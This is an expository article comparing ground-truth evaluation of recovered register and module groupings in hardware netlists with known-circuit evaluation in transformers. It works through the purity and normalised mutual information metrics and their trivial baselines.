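# Ground-truth evaluation of recovered modules in hardware netlists and in transformers with known circuits

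## What is being recovered, and why a known answer is needed

Hardware reverse engineering reconstructs a chip's design from the finished product. Mechanistic interpretability is similar work on neural networks. Researchers try to work out which algorithm a trained model implements and which of its parts carry out each step. In both fields, people can have complete low-level data without knowing how the system is organised. An analyst may have a list of every logic gate in a chip and every wire between them, but the list doesn't show which gates belong together. Similarly, a researcher with a model's weights can compute every number that arises inside it and still not know which parts of the network do a given job.

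Ground-truth evaluation tests recovery methods on cases where the correct organisation is already known. Hardware researchers take a chip design whose source is public, strip out its structure, run their method on what remains and compare the result with the source. Nobody writes the algorithm of an ordinary trained network, so interpretability researchers build transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, around an algorithm chosen beforehand.

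### A chip before and after flattening

A digital chip consists largely of gates and flip-flops. A gate computes a simple logical function of its inputs, such as AND or XOR (which gives 1 when its two inputs differ). A flip-flop stores one bit and takes a new value only when the chip-wide clock signal ticks. Designers usually write register-transfer level (RTL) code rather than working with gates and flip-flops directly. RTL code describes the chip in terms of named registers and modules. A register, or word, is a group of flip-flops that the designer treated as one multi-bit value. A module is a named block with its own inputs and outputs, and it may contain other modules.

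In an example chip, a counter feeds an adder. The counter holds a 4-bit number and adds one to it at every tick. The adder adds a 4-bit offset from outside the chip to that number and stores the result.

```
module counter
    register count[3:0]
    at each clock tick:  count = count + 1

module adder
    input    offset[3:0]
    register sum[3:0]
    at each clock tick:  sum = count + offset
```

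Synthesis is the automatic translation of such code into gates and flip-flops. In its later steps, the open-source synthesis program Yosys converts the logic to functions on single bits, optimises them, and maps the result to cells from a library, according to YosysHQ's documentation. Ignoring any carry out of the top bit, a textbook translation of the small design needs 28 elements: eight flip-flops, six gates to add one to the count, and fourteen gates to add the offset.

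Flattening replaces each module with its contents, which removes the module boundaries and puts all gates at one level. According to YosysHQ, this lets the synthesis program make optimisations between modules that it would otherwise miss. For example, if the designer fixes the offset at one, the adder computes exactly what the counter computes for its own next value, and the program can keep one set of gates to serve both. Those gates then no longer clearly belong to one module.

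The product is a gate-level netlist, the list of gates and flip-flops and the wires between them. Someone who recovered the small design from a physical chip would see something like this, with arbitrary numbers where the names used to be:

```
G11 = NOT(FF3)            FF3 loads G11
G2  = XOR(FF7, FF3)       FF7 loads G2
G16 = XOR(FF3, IN1)       FF1 loads G16
G5  = AND(FF3, IN1)
... 16 more gates, 5 more flip-flops
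```

A patient reader can work backwards. FF3 loads the opposite of its own value at every tick, as the lowest bit of a counter does. FF7 flips whenever FF3 holds a 1, so it looks like the next bit up. FF1 combines FF3 with an outside input and is probably the lowest bit of a sum. That last inference is uncertain even in a design of 28 elements, and a modern chip has millions of gates.

According to *Highway to HAL* (Wallat, Albartus and colleagues, 2019), a flat netlist is hard to read because it lacks descriptive labels, module boundaries and the hierarchy of modules. Practitioners call what remains a "sea of gates". *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, divides netlist analysis into four steps: partitioning the gates into groups, identifying what each group does, recovering the algorithm that the groups carry out together, and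 making sense of that algorithm in its setting. The known-answer tests relevant here mostly concern the first step, partitioning the gates into words or modules.

Partitioning methods rely on regularities in how people design chips. The bits of one word tend to have similar logic feeding them. Flip-flops under the same control signals, such as a common reset, often belong to one word. The bits of a register usually connect to the same neighbouring registers. These regularities have exceptions, and the first two hold poorly in the small design. A single inverter feeds the lowest bit of the count, while the top bit needs an XOR and two ANDs, so similar logic is not a reliable way to group the counter's bits. All eight flip-flops share one clock and have no other control signal, so a method that relied on control signals alone would put them all in one group. Connections distinguish the two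 registers better, because every flip-flop of the count feeds both the count and the sum, while the flip-flops of the sum feed neither.

One method returns a single group of eight, and another returns two groups of four. Anyone with the RTL can see which is right, but the netlist alone doesn't show it.

### A transformer as a graph

A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the sequence it keeps a vector of numbers, which the layers update in turn. These vectors make up the residual stream, which *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes as a kind of memory that each layer reads from and adds to, so that earlier layers can pass information to later ones.

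Two kinds of layer alternate. An attention layer moves information between positions, and it consists of several attention heads that work side by side. If $x$ is the matrix of the residual stream, with one row per position, a head first computes a table of weights

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}(x\,W_{QK}\,x^T)$$

and then adds $A\,x\,W_{OV}$ to the stream. The softmax turns each row of the table into positive weights that sum to one. The learned matrix $W_{QK}$ thus settles how much each position draws on each other position, and $W_{OV}$ settles what the head carries across. The second kind of layer, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. It computes $\sigma(xW_1)W_2$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned matrices and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero.

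Every head and every MLP adds its output to the stream, so the input of a later component is the sum of the token embeddings (the vectors with which the stream starts) and the outputs of earlier components. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a graph in which the heads and MLPs are nodes and an edge runs from one component to any later one that can receive its output. A toy transformer with three layers of four heads, each layer followed by an MLP, has 15 nodes and 87 possible edges. Most of these may be idle for any one task. The circuit is the subset of components and connections that carries out the task.

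Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, give a circuit about as small as the counter and adder, simplified from one that other researchers had traced by hand. The task is to complete sentences such as "After Ana and Luis had lunch, Luis gave the bill to", where the right continuation is "Ana". Three heads suffice:

- The duplicate-token head finds a token that occurs twice and outputs the position of its first occurrence. Here that is position 4, the first "Luis".
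- The S-inhibition head (S stands for the subject of the sentence) copies the token at that position and passes it on.
- The name-mover head raises the scores of all names except the one it has received, which leaves "Ana" ahead of "Luis".

In the toy transformer, the three heads would sit in successive layers. The circuit would contain 3 of the 15 nodes and 2 of the 87 edges, not counting connections to the input and output.

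Nobody can see this by looking at the weights, so researchers usually use ablation, which means replacing a component's activation (the value it outputs on a given input) with another value and watching what changes. The replacement may be zero, an average over many inputs, or the value that the same component produced on a different input. For example, suppose the different input is "After Ana and Luis had lunch, Ana gave the bill to". On this sentence the duplicate-token head outputs position 2. If a researcher runs the model on the original sentence but inserts this output, the S-inhibition head should copy "Ana", the name-mover head should exclude "Ana", and the model should answer "Luis". The same swap in a head outside the circuit should not change the answer.

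Circuit discovery is any procedure that proposes which components or edges form the circuit for a task. Researchers can do it by hand, one ablation at a time. Automatic methods search for a subgraph that scores well on a measure of agreement with the full model. A common measure is faithfulness, which is whether the network still performs the task after everything outside the proposed circuit is ablated.

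### Nothing to check against

In *DANA Universal Dataflow Analysis for Gate-Level Netlist Reverse Engineering*, Albartus, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020) present a method that groups flip-flops into registers, and they score it on public designs. They also note that an analyst working on a real chip has no measure of the output's quality. The groups look much the same whether they are right or wrong.

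The lack of a known answer causes problems even before a method produces a result. Many methods require the user to set a threshold or a search depth, and the output can change a great deal with the choice. On a known design, the user can try several values and keep the one that works, but Albartus and colleagues point out that an analyst with an unknown netlist has no reliable way to choose a value and cannot easily verify the choice afterwards. They designed their own method without such parameters largely for that reason.

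Interpretability researchers describe the same problem. Lindner and colleagues note that the programs transformers learn are often unknown, so it is unclear whether an interpretation has succeeded. Gupta and colleagues add that earlier work often relied on comparisons with circuits that people had worked out by hand, an approach they consider laborious and possibly unreliable.

Some checks are possible even without a known answer. An analyst who suspects that a block of gates is, say, a multiplier can use formal verification, a family of methods for proving that two circuits compute the same function. A successful proof is good evidence, but the analyst must first guess the block's function and cut the block out of the netlist, and that cut is the step in doubt. Karadağ and colleagues note that some methods for identifying modules assume a perfect partition.

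In transformers, a proposed circuit can be tested for faithfulness without knowing the true circuit. Faithfulness alone is easy to satisfy, because the whole network, proposed as its own circuit, passes perfectly. Researchers therefore also look for small circuits, but the result then depends on how they weigh size against faithfulness and on which ablation method they use. Gupta and colleagues argue that a checking procedure should be judged by how well it distinguishes true circuits from false ones in practice, and testing this requires networks whose true circuits are known. The argument seems right to methodologists on either side of the comparison, and it means that internal checks cannot replace known circuits, because known circuits are needed to validate the checks.

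### What a score claims

A ground-truth score measures how well one method recovers the known structure of one object. For a netlist synthesised in a particular way, it measures how closely the groups the method returns match the designer's own. For a transformer with a known circuit, it measures how many of the components the method finds, out of those that actually carry out the task. The main advantage of such a score is that it does not depend on whether the result looks plausible to an expert.

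Ground-truth evaluation covers only the kind of structure that the reference records. *A Survey of Algorithmic Methods in IC Reverse Engineering* (Azriel, Speith and colleagues, 2021) points out that reverse engineering has no formally defined goal and that how to measure the information recovered is still an open question. In the survey's example, regular word-level blocks, such as arithmetic units, are easy to find and make up most of the gates in many circuits. A method that finds only these blocks will score well on the share of gates identified but leave the irregular control logic obscure, though that logic probably holds more of the information.

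How well a method's result on a test case predicts whether it will find structure elsewhere depends on how closely the test case resembles the new one. Hardware researchers have often tested on cases that resemble real chips rather poorly. Albartus and colleagues complain that the field's most popular benchmark suite, ISCAS'85, was over 30 years old when they wrote. Its circuits have at most about 3,500 gates and contain no flip-flops, so they cannot test a method for recovering registers. Karadağ and colleagues report that almost all the algorithms they reviewed assume an error-free netlist, although recovery from a physical chip introduces errors. They also report that some evaluations use netlists that were not optimised across module boundaries or that contain only arithmetic. A high score under such conditions is weak evidence that a method will work on a commercial chip, but a low score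 is stronger evidence that it will not, because the commercial chip is harder.

Gupta and colleagues have a similar worry about transformers compiled directly from a program, because most of their weights are zero, unlike those of networks that learned their task. The inference is also harder for transformers because a naturally trained model, one trained only to do its task, has no equivalent of a chip's RTL. The makers of an unknown chip have its RTL on file, so an analyst's reconstruction is right or wrong by that standard even if the analyst never sees it.

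## Building the ground truth for a netlist from its original design

Synthesis programs carry many names over from the RTL into the netlist, and those names show which word or module an element came from. Hardware researchers usually build the reference grouping from these names instead of writing it by hand, and they do not give the method they are testing access to the names.

### From source code to labelled netlist

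For example, Albartus and colleagues built the ground truth for DANA, their register-grouping method, from nine open-source designs: five cryptographic cores, three processors, and OpenTitan, a security chip that combines one of those processors with cryptographic units on a shared bus.

They synthesised each design twice, once for an ASIC (a chip whose circuit the manufacturer fixes) and once for an FPGA (a chip of ready-made elements that the user configures). An FPGA implements most logic in look-up tables, small memories that store the output for every combination of a few inputs, so one table can replace several gates. Their core for AES, a standard cipher, has 144,303 gates as an ASIC netlist but 7,678 elements as an FPGA netlist. A method that works on both kinds of netlist is less likely to depend on features specific to one technology.

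The team flattened all the netlists and optimised them for area, to use as little of the chip as possible. In the ASIC versions they also gated the clock, a common way to save power by stopping the clock signal for idle registers. OpenTitan's developers had built its whole tool flow around FPGAs, so for the ASIC version Albartus and colleagues replaced FPGA-specific elements such as memory blocks with black boxes, which have connections but no visible contents. They consider the remaining number of flip-flops realistic and say that the main data paths did not change.

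Flattening removes the module boundaries, but the synthesis program can still write the original path into each element's name. For some of the flip-flops in the small counter-and-adder design, the labels would look like this:

```
original name        number in netlist    reference group
counter/count[0]     FF3                  count
counter/count[1]     FF7                  count
adder/sum[0]         FF1                  sum
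... 5 more flip-flops
```

A script can then group the flip-flops whose names differ only in the bit number, which here gives two groups of four. Albartus and colleagues automated this step for their netlists and put every flip-flop in exactly one group.

The names must not influence the method's output. DANA uses only the connections between flip-flops and the control signals they share, so the team could leave the names in the netlist until the comparison. Narayanan, Nathamuni Venkatesan and colleagues (2023) were stricter in *Reverse Engineering Word-Level Models from Look-Up Table Netlists*. They synthesised eleven designs for FPGAs with full flattening and replaced every original wire name that might hint at a signal's role with a random one. This prevents the names from leaking information even if a program reads them by accident.

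Narayanan and colleagues also had their tools write new RTL from the netlist, then used a formal verification program to test whether it behaves the same way as the source. This is a demanding test of function, but it provides little evidence about grouping, because a file that listed every netlist element separately, with no words or modules, would also pass.

Nathamuni-Venkatesan, Narayanan and colleagues (2023), from the same laboratory in Cincinnati, used the source hierarchy itself as the reference in *Word-Level Structure Identification In FPGA Designs Using Cell Proximity Information*. They could do this because the synthesis program Vivado includes hierarchy information in the flat netlist it exports. They gave each element one number for its group in the source and another for the group their method had put it in. The comparison needs only these two lists of numbers, in the same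 order.

The reference covers look-up tables, memories and flip-flops, but excludes the FPGA's ready-made arithmetic blocks. It therefore tests more of the netlist than a register grouping does, but its labels are harder to justify, because a look-up table can combine logic from several places in the source but receives only one group number.

### Words, modules and whole cores

A reference grouping must also be defined at a particular level of the design hierarchy. *The Old Frontier of Reverse Engineering* (Meade, Shamsi and colleagues, 2018) describes a large chip as a hierarchy of reusable design blocks, which contain modules, which in turn contain words. An analyst could partition the netlist at any of these levels. In the counter-and-adder design, the word level has two groups of four flip-flops each. The module level adds the gates, so the counter has ten elements and the adder has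 eighteen. At the level of the whole design, all 28 elements form one group, which would be useless to someone looking for registers.

Meade and colleagues chose words and took them from the RTL for four netlists. The resulting references differ a good deal in how finely they divide the flip-flops (the averages follow from the paper's counts):

| Netlist | Flip-flops | Words in the reference | Average bits per word |
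|---|---|---|---|
| AES cipher | 6,720 | 405 | 16.6 |
| MSP430 processor | 734 | 133 | 5.5 |
| 8051 processor | 578 | 121 | 4.8 |
| RSA cipher | 295 | 16 | 18.4 |

AES encrypts data in blocks of 128 bits, but the average word in the AES reference has about 17 bits. A method that recovered the full 128-bit blocks would find real structure but merge many of the reference's words.

Some methods look for much larger units. *HAWKEYE* (Leander, Paar and colleagues, 2024) is designed to find encryption hardware and proposes whole cipher cores as candidates. Its published archive includes the netlists and separate files that specify the correct answer. The scripts count the true ciphers and false alarms among the candidates, both on isolated designs and on complete systems.

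The procedure was less automatic for OpenTitan. HAWKEYE returned 25 candidates, and for each one the researchers picked a random gate from its output register and worked out by hand which part of the chip that gate belonged to. This check exposes false alarms, but noticing a missed cipher also requires knowing which ciphers the chip contains.

Other methods, such as the well-known GNN-RE, classify individual gates. GNN-RE uses a graph neural network, a model that learns from the connections between the elements of a graph. According to *Embracing Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Security* (2022), it identifies which sub-circuit, such as an adder or a multiplier, each gate belongs to. Register names are of limited help for labeling individual gates, because the synthesis program creates most of them and the designer never named them.

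*Wrong Code, Right Structure* (2026), which builds on GNN-RE, describes the usual solution. The researchers first synthesize the design with its module boundaries preserved, so every gate lies inside a known module. They then flatten the design and give each gate its module's label, such as "counter" or "adder" in the small design.

Keeping the module boundaries during synthesis gives clean labels, because the synthesis program cannot merge logic from two modules and so no gate belongs to both. The drawback is that synthesis for a real product often merges such logic. Karadağ and colleagues cite GNN-RE as an example of a method evaluated on netlists without this optimisation.

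The test circuits are also rather uniform. *AppGNN* (2022) lists seven GNN-RE data sets, all built around adders and multipliers, some with multiplexers, comparators or subtractors added. The average circuit size in each data set ranges from about 2,200 to 3,600 elements. Labels are easy to define for these circuits because the circuits contain little besides textbook arithmetic.

Labels can also describe a role instead of a group. *ReIGNN* (2021) presents a method that separates state registers, which record the current step of a control sequence, from registers that hold data. The correct labels come from the RTL. Synthesising each design under four sets of constraints produced 40 netlists, and using a different encoding of the control states produced 40 more. Once a design has reliable labels, varying the synthesis like this is an easy way to find out whether a method depends on one style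 of synthesis.

### How the reference can be wrong

Register names record how a designer chose to write the RTL, which may not match how the hardware works. Albartus and colleagues call their own references "just approximations" for this reason. They ran into the problem when they used DANA's output to find OpenTitan's HMAC unit, which computes message authentication codes. They expected one 512-bit message buffer, but DANA had returned sixteen 32-bit registers. The official specification describes sixteen registers, so DANA was right by that standard. If the designers had declared one 512-bit register instead, the same output would have counted as a serious error, even though the buffer would have served the same purpose.

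A second difficulty is that synthesis changes which flip-flops exist. In OpenTitan's 32-bit processor, the program counter register holds the address of the current instruction. The address always increases in multiples of two, so its lowest bit never changes, and the synthesised register has only 31 flip-flops. Someone who copied the width from a description of the processor would look for one flip-flop too many.

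Larger changes occur between the ASIC and FPGA versions of a design. In the tests of DANA, the DES core has 1,976 flip-flops in both netlists, but the ibex processor drops from 2,354 in the ASIC netlist to 1,028 in the FPGA netlist, and the AES core drops from 6,720 to 3,968. Narayanan and colleagues also tested an AES core with 3,968 flip-flops, and their FPGA netlist contains 172 memory elements. The 2,752 missing flip-flops amount to exactly sixteen for each memory element, so Vivado probably moved registers into the memories. A reference made from flip-flop names has no entry for registers moved this way, so researchers need a new reference for every netlist, even when the RTL stays the same.

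Synthesis programs also duplicate logic, usually to meet timing or placement constraints. Albartus and colleagues describe cases where several identical sets of gates compute the same function from the same inputs. DANA merges these copies before comparing control signals, because otherwise two flip-flops with the same reset might seem to have different resets.

Merging is harder to handle in a reference. In the counter-and-adder design with the offset fixed at one, the synthesis program can merge flip-flops as well as gates if both registers start at zero. It then keeps four flip-flops instead of eight, and each one stores a bit of both words. Each flip-flop keeps only one name, perhaps `count`, so the script finds one register and misses `sum`. A method that returned this single group would get a perfect score, but an analyst would still not know that the RTL contained two registers.

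Meade and colleagues call this problem multi-membership. They say it can arise when redundant signals are merged, when a wire's behaviour depends on a control signal, or when mistakes in the RTL carry over into the netlist. A reference that puts every flip-flop in exactly one group cannot represent this overlap. It could list two groups for a shared element, but scores designed for non-overlapping groups would then not apply directly.

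The most basic problem remains even if synthesis changes nothing. McKendrick, Simpson and colleagues, in *Leveraging FPGA Primitives to Improve Word Reconstruction during Netlist Reverse Engineering*, illustrate it with the register that holds a processor's current instruction. An instruction usually consists of an opcode, which selects the operation, and several arguments. One designer may declare the whole instruction as one register, while another declares a register for each field. With invented widths for a 16-bit processor, the two versions might look like this:

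```
version 1:    instr[15:0]

version 2:    opcode[3:0]    target[3:0]    source_a[3:0]    source_b[3:0]
```

Both versions produce the same sixteen flip-flops with the same wiring, but the first gives a reference with one group of sixteen and the second gives four groups of four. A method that ignores names receives the same input for both, so it must return the same result. That result can't match both references, because one group of sixteen merges the four words in the second reference, and four groups of four split the single word in the first.

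The four small groups may well be more useful to an analyst, since the opcode and the arguments usually feed different logic, but they score lower against the first reference. McKendrick and colleagues conclude that different RTL descriptions can produce the same netlist, and that no algorithm could reproduce the designer's words in every case. They still use register names as their reference because they know of nothing better. A score slightly below perfect may therefore reflect how the designer wrote the RTL rather than a fault in the method.

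Meade et al. had already listed three problems in evaluating a partition of a netlist: finding a meaningful measure that compares methods fairly, handling references in which words overlap, and choosing a reference when several could be correct. For the first, they proposed normalised mutual information (NMI), which measures how much knowing one grouping reduces uncertainty about the other. They set the last problem aside by assuming that each netlist has one correct partition. Albartus et al. and McKendrick et al. later adopted NMI, but their references still allow each flip-flop only one word and each netlist only one correct partition.

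### Which designs people test on

Researchers can build a reference only for a design whose source they have, which limits their choice. For a long time many of them used ISCAS'85, a suite of small circuits without flip-flops that Albartus and colleagues criticise as outdated. Its original circuits come at gate level, so Hansen, Yalcin and Hayes reverse engineered them at the University of Michigan to produce the high-level models in *ISCAS HLM*. A result that differs from one of these models may be an error or another reasonable reading of the circuit. If a design was first written in RTL, the RTL is at least a record of what the designer wrote.

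OpenCores, a website for open hardware designs, has become a common source of circuits with RTL. Its designs vary in purpose but are often small. Nathamuni-Venkatesan and colleagues tested on thirteen with between 153 and 3,607 elements. Narayanan and colleagues used eleven, ranging from a simple processor with 133 elements to an image-processing circuit with 12,588.

McKendrick and colleagues found that average scores were often much lower on larger and more varied designs. They therefore used VTR7, a benchmark suite common in FPGA research whose designs come from a range of real applications. VTR7 was probably a better test of general performance, but it also suited their method, which uses an FPGA's built-in adders, memories and multipliers as clues to word boundaries. They had noted that most of the OpenCores designs contain few such blocks.

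Of the nine designs used for DANA, OpenTitan is the closest to a commercial product. Its ASIC netlist has 90,688 gates and 22,134 flip-flops, and it combines units with very different tasks. The AES core has more gates but is probably easier to understand, because its designer unrolled the cipher, giving each round of encryption its own copy of the hardware. Gate count is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. The designs are not fully independent, since the ibex processor appears both on its own and inside OpenTitan.

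Albartus and colleagues published their netlists so that later researchers could start from the same designs. The collection, emsec's *hal-benchmarks* (2020), accompanies HAL, an open-source program for analysing netlists. According to a listing of the repository, it was last changed in November 2020, a few months after its creation.

Publishing a netlist does not guarantee that others can repeat an evaluation. Karadağ and colleagues tried to reproduce the main results of papers that had released code or data, and they succeeded with HAWKEYE but not with DANA. All the available programs could run. They attribute such failures across the field to missing materials, including datasets, ground truth and scoring tools. A benchmark therefore needs to include the netlist, its ground truth and the script that compares the ground truth with a method's output.

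Karadağ and colleagues say in their survey that a benchmark's publishers should have legal permission to share it and should provide ground truth where possible, and that researchers should agree on measures that reflect practical use. For netlists, they suggest including labels for individual gates, the module hierarchy, the RTL and the design specification. Someone would also have to maintain the collection and publish numbered versions as chips change.

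Including all these materials would make some of the problems with names easier to manage. Researchers could score the same result at both the word and module levels, and they could consult the specification when a name seemed misleading. However, several RTL designs could still produce the same netlist, and the benchmark would contain only one of them. The benchmark could accept more than one grouping where a designer could reasonably have chosen either, but someone would have to identify those cases by hand.

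Karadağ and colleagues also want tests on complex netlists synthesised with different optimisation strategies and damaged with realistic errors. Such errors suit ground-truth evaluation because researchers can record the correct groups from a clean netlist before adding errors to the copy that the method analyses. Modern commercial designs are much harder to obtain. The survey proposes that chip manufacturers contribute some, with verified ground truth, but concedes that they may have little incentive to do so.

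## Scoring a recovered grouping against the original design

A recovered grouping rarely matches the reference grouping exactly, so researchers need to measure how close they are. They have mainly used gate coverage, counts of recovered words, purity and normalised mutual information (NMI). Each later measure fixes a fault in an earlier one, but a result with no groups can still get a respectable score on purity and NMI.

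### Coverage and word counts

*Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Structural and Functional Analyses* (Subramanyan, Tsiskaridze and colleagues, 2013) presents algorithms that search a netlist for familiar components such as adders, counters and register files. It scores the result by coverage, the percentage of gates that the algorithms assign to some component. On eight test circuits, coverage ranged from just over 45% to 93%. The paper also reports a test on a large commercial-style chip with 375,090 combinational elements (gates and similar parts that store nothing). Removing redundant buffers and inverters left 168,730 elements, and the algorithms covered 68% of them.

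For many of the components, the program uses formal verification to match a block to a library entry, so a block labelled as an adder probably does add. But coverage doesn't show whether the designer had an adder there or whether the block's boundary is in the right place. Meade and colleagues' main criticism of the work is that nobody can tell how much of the coverage is correct.

Different algorithms often put the same gate in different components. Subramanyan and colleagues resolve these overlaps by choosing the set of non-overlapping components that covers the most gates. This is a sensible way to tidy the output, but it means the program maximises coverage, the same measure used to judge it. They also offer a version that returns the fewest components needed to reach a chosen coverage, because a shorter list is easier to read. Neither version uses the original design, so a program could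 reach 100% coverage by labelling the whole chip as a single component.

Counting recovered words requires the original design. In *On using control signals for word-level identification in a gate-level netlist*, Tashjian and Davoodi (2015) use control signals to help group wires into words. According to Meade and colleagues, Tashjian and Davoodi measured accuracy by the percentage of reference words that their method found in full or in fragments.

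Merging words can leave such a count unchanged. Suppose a method returns all eight flip-flops in the small counter-and-adder design as one group. The counter's four bits are together, and so are the four bits of the sum, so a generous count would be two words out of two. Meade and colleagues make the same argument about a pair of words, and add that they don't know whether Tashjian and Davoodi allowed for it. A stricter count would include a word only if its group contained nothing else. But then a single stray flip-flop would make a nearly perfect recovery of a 128-bit register count as a complete failure, so a graded measure is needed.

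### Purity and normalised mutual information

Purity is graded, and it catches merging. Call the reference groups $T_1, T_2, \dots$ and the recovered groups $P_1, P_2, \dots$, and let $N$ be the number of elements. Then

$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \max_j |P_k \cap T_j|$$

Purity is the fraction of all $N$ elements that come from the most common reference group in their recovered group. The single group of eight has a purity of 4/8, or 0.5.

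McKendrick and colleagues describe a slightly different calculation, which averages the purities of the individual groups. Suppose a method puts all four bits of the count and two bits of the sum in one group, and each of the other two sum bits in its own group. The formula above gives (4 + 1 + 1)/8 = 0.75, but averaging over the three groups gives 0.89 because each one-bit group has as much weight as the group of six.

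Under either definition, splitting a register never lowers purity. A method that puts every flip-flop in its own group scores a perfect 1. Albartus and colleagues and McKendrick and colleagues both point this out, and therefore report NMI alongside purity.

NMI is based on entropy, which here is the average number of bits of information needed to specify which group an element belongs to. For the reference it is

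$$H(T) = -\sum_j \frac{|T_j|}{N}\log_2\frac{|T_j|}{N}$$

and $H(P)$ is the same thing for the recovered groups. The mutual information is the number of bits that one grouping provides about the other:

$$I(T,P) = \sum_{j,k} \frac{|T_j \cap P_k|}{N}\log_2\frac{N\,|T_j \cap P_k|}{|T_j|\,|P_k|}$$

To get a score between 0 and 1, Nathamuni-Venkatesan and colleagues divide by the mean of the two entropies, which is the usual choice in this field:

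$$\text{NMI} = \frac{2\,I(T,P)}{H(T)+H(P)}$$

Any base of logarithm gives the same NMI, because the base cancels.

In the small design, the reference has two equal groups, so its entropy is 1 bit. Putting all eight flip-flops in one cluster gives a grouping with zero entropy and no information about the reference, so its NMI is 0. Meade and colleagues mention this case as an example of how NMI behaves. NMI improves here on a word count that would have given the same output a perfect score. They did not discuss the opposite case, where every flip-flop is in its own cluster, which is more awkward for NMI.

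### DES and SHA-3

Two of the lower scores that Albartus and colleagues report for DANA show how purity and NMI respond to opposite errors.

The DES cipher encrypts data in 16 rounds. In the unrolled core used to test DANA, each round has its own 56-bit key register and two 32-bit registers for the halves of the data. With no hints about register sizes, DANA merged the three registers of each round into one 120-bit group. The published scores are a purity of 0.48 and an NMI of 0.84.

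An idealised design with 16 identical rounds is enough to show where these come from. It has 1,920 flip-flops, compared with 1,976 in the real netlist.

- The largest register in each recovered group has 56 of the 120 flip-flops, so purity is 56/120 = 0.47.
- The 16 recovered groups are equal in size, so their entropy is $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits.
- The reference also needs 4 bits to specify the round, and then $\frac{56}{120}\log_2\frac{120}{56} + \frac{64}{120}\log_2\frac{120}{32} = 1.53$ bits to specify the register within the round, which makes 5.53 bits.
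- Knowing an element's register settles which recovered group it is in, so the mutual information is the full 4 bits.
- NMI is therefore 2 × 4/(5.53 + 4) = 8/9.53 = 0.84.

DANA separated all 16 rounds correctly, and Albartus and colleagues argue that the result is not wrong. That seems fair for an analyst who wants to know how the cipher is laid out, but one looking for the key register would still have to divide each group of 120. When the researchers gave DANA the expected register sizes, it divided the groups itself, and both scores rose to 0.98.

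SHA-3, a hash function, has the opposite problem. Its ASIC netlist has 2,245 flip-flops, 1,600 of which hold the main state. DANA recovered the state register as one group but split another register into a chain of pieces of about 32 bits each. Purity stayed at 0.99 because almost no group mixed flip-flops from different registers, but NMI fell to 0.67. Albartus and colleagues think an analyst would still recognise the pieces as one unit because they connect only to one another and to the state register.

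This score is much lower than the one for DES, even though about 70% of the SHA-3 flip-flops are in exactly the right group and none of the DES rounds' registers came out as a group of its own. The reason is the low entropy of the SHA-3 reference. Suppose, again as an idealisation, that the design has just two registers, one of 1,600 bits and one of 640, and that the method splits the smaller one into twenty pieces of 32. The reference entropy is only 0.86 bits, because there are two groups and one is much larger. The split raises the recovered entropy to 2.10 bits, and NMI drops to 1.73/2.96 = 0.58. (The real score is a little higher, probably because the real design has some further small registers.) The same kind of split would lower NMI much less in a design with hundreds of registers. An NMI of 0.84 therefore does not mean that about 84% of the registers were recovered.

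### The score for doing nothing

If every flip-flop in the idealised DES design is in its own group, purity is 1. The recovered entropy is $\log_2 1920 = 10.91$ bits and the mutual information equals the reference entropy of 5.53 bits, so NMI is 11.06/16.44 = 0.67.

DANA also scores 0.67 on SHA-3, but ungrouped flip-flops would score only 0.14 in the idealised SHA-3 design. An NMI of 0.67 is therefore well above the trivial result on SHA-3 and equal to it on the other design. Meade and colleagues chose NMI partly because they understood it to be a fair measure whatever the entropy of the reference, but these two baselines suggest that it isn't.

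McKendrick and colleagues write that keeping clusters very small will make NMI low. Whether it does depends on the design. If all words have the same width $w$, ungrouped flip-flops score

$$\text{NMI} = \frac{2(\log N - \log w)}{2\log N - \log w}$$

For 32-bit words this is 0.57 in a design with ten words, and 0.86 in one with about a million flip-flops. The floor rises as the netlist gets larger and as words get narrower, so the same NMI is less impressive on a larger chip or one with narrower words. Albartus and colleagues conclude from their tests that high purity and high NMI together reliably indicate good recovery. This is reasonable for wide registers, but 1,024 flip-flops in two-bit words would score a purity of 1 and an NMI of 0.95 even if every flip-flop were left in its own group.

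Nathamuni-Venkatesan and colleagues, who group FPGA elements by their position on the device, take an NMI of 0.5 or more to mean that they have inferred the actual hierarchy to a significant degree. That threshold is unsafe because even in the counter-and-adder design, eight ungrouped flip-flops reach it exactly. The recovered grouping has an entropy of 3 bits and the mutual information is 1 bit, so NMI is 2/(1 + 3) = 0.5.

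Their paper also includes counts of pairs, which are enough to test the threshold on real designs. A pair of elements is correct if both groupings put the two together or both keep them apart. Accuracy, also called the Rand index, is the share of correct pairs. For a signal-processing design called hilbert, with 1,044 elements, they report an NMI of 0.71 and an accuracy of 0.98, but only 22% of the pairs their method put together belong together in the source. Accuracy is high because nearly all pairs belong apart, so leaving every element ungrouped would have scored 0.99.

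NMI is no better here, although the paper describes it as the more reliable of the two metrics. The pair counts imply that the average element of hilbert belongs to a reference group of 13.5 elements. The reference entropy is therefore at least $\log_2(1044/13.5) = 6.27$ bits, so leaving every element ungrouped would give an NMI of at least 0.77, higher than the method's 0.71. Across all 13 designs, the same calculation gives ungrouped elements an average NMI of at least 0.74, compared with the method's published average of 0.73.

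The method can still be useful, although the NMI scores are not evidence of this. Some of the groups it finds clearly help an analyst, such as two four-bit units in hilbert that work on halves of the same word, while a list of single elements is no help.

A similar check is possible for the four netlists that Meade and colleagues used, since they give each one's flip-flop count and reference entropy. They don't state the base of the logarithm, but it is very probably the natural logarithm. That would mean a typical word (a geometric mean over flip-flops) has about 7 bits in the 8051, an 8-bit processor, and about 32 bits in a core for AES with 128-bit blocks. Base 2 would give about 26 and 164 bits, which are much less plausible.

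On that assumption, ungrouped flip-flops would have the scores in the middle column below, which are calculated from the published entropies and do not appear in the paper. The last column gives the published averages for REBUS, a method that starts from known input words and follows the flow of data. Each average is taken over multiple similarity thresholds, and the table shows the range of these averages across different search depths.

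| Netlist | NMI with every flip-flop alone | Average NMI of REBUS |
|---|---|---|
| AES | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| MSP430 | 0.79 | 0.78 to 0.80 |
| 8051 | 0.83 | 0.81 to 0.84 |
| RSA | 0.62 | 0.63 to 0.69 |

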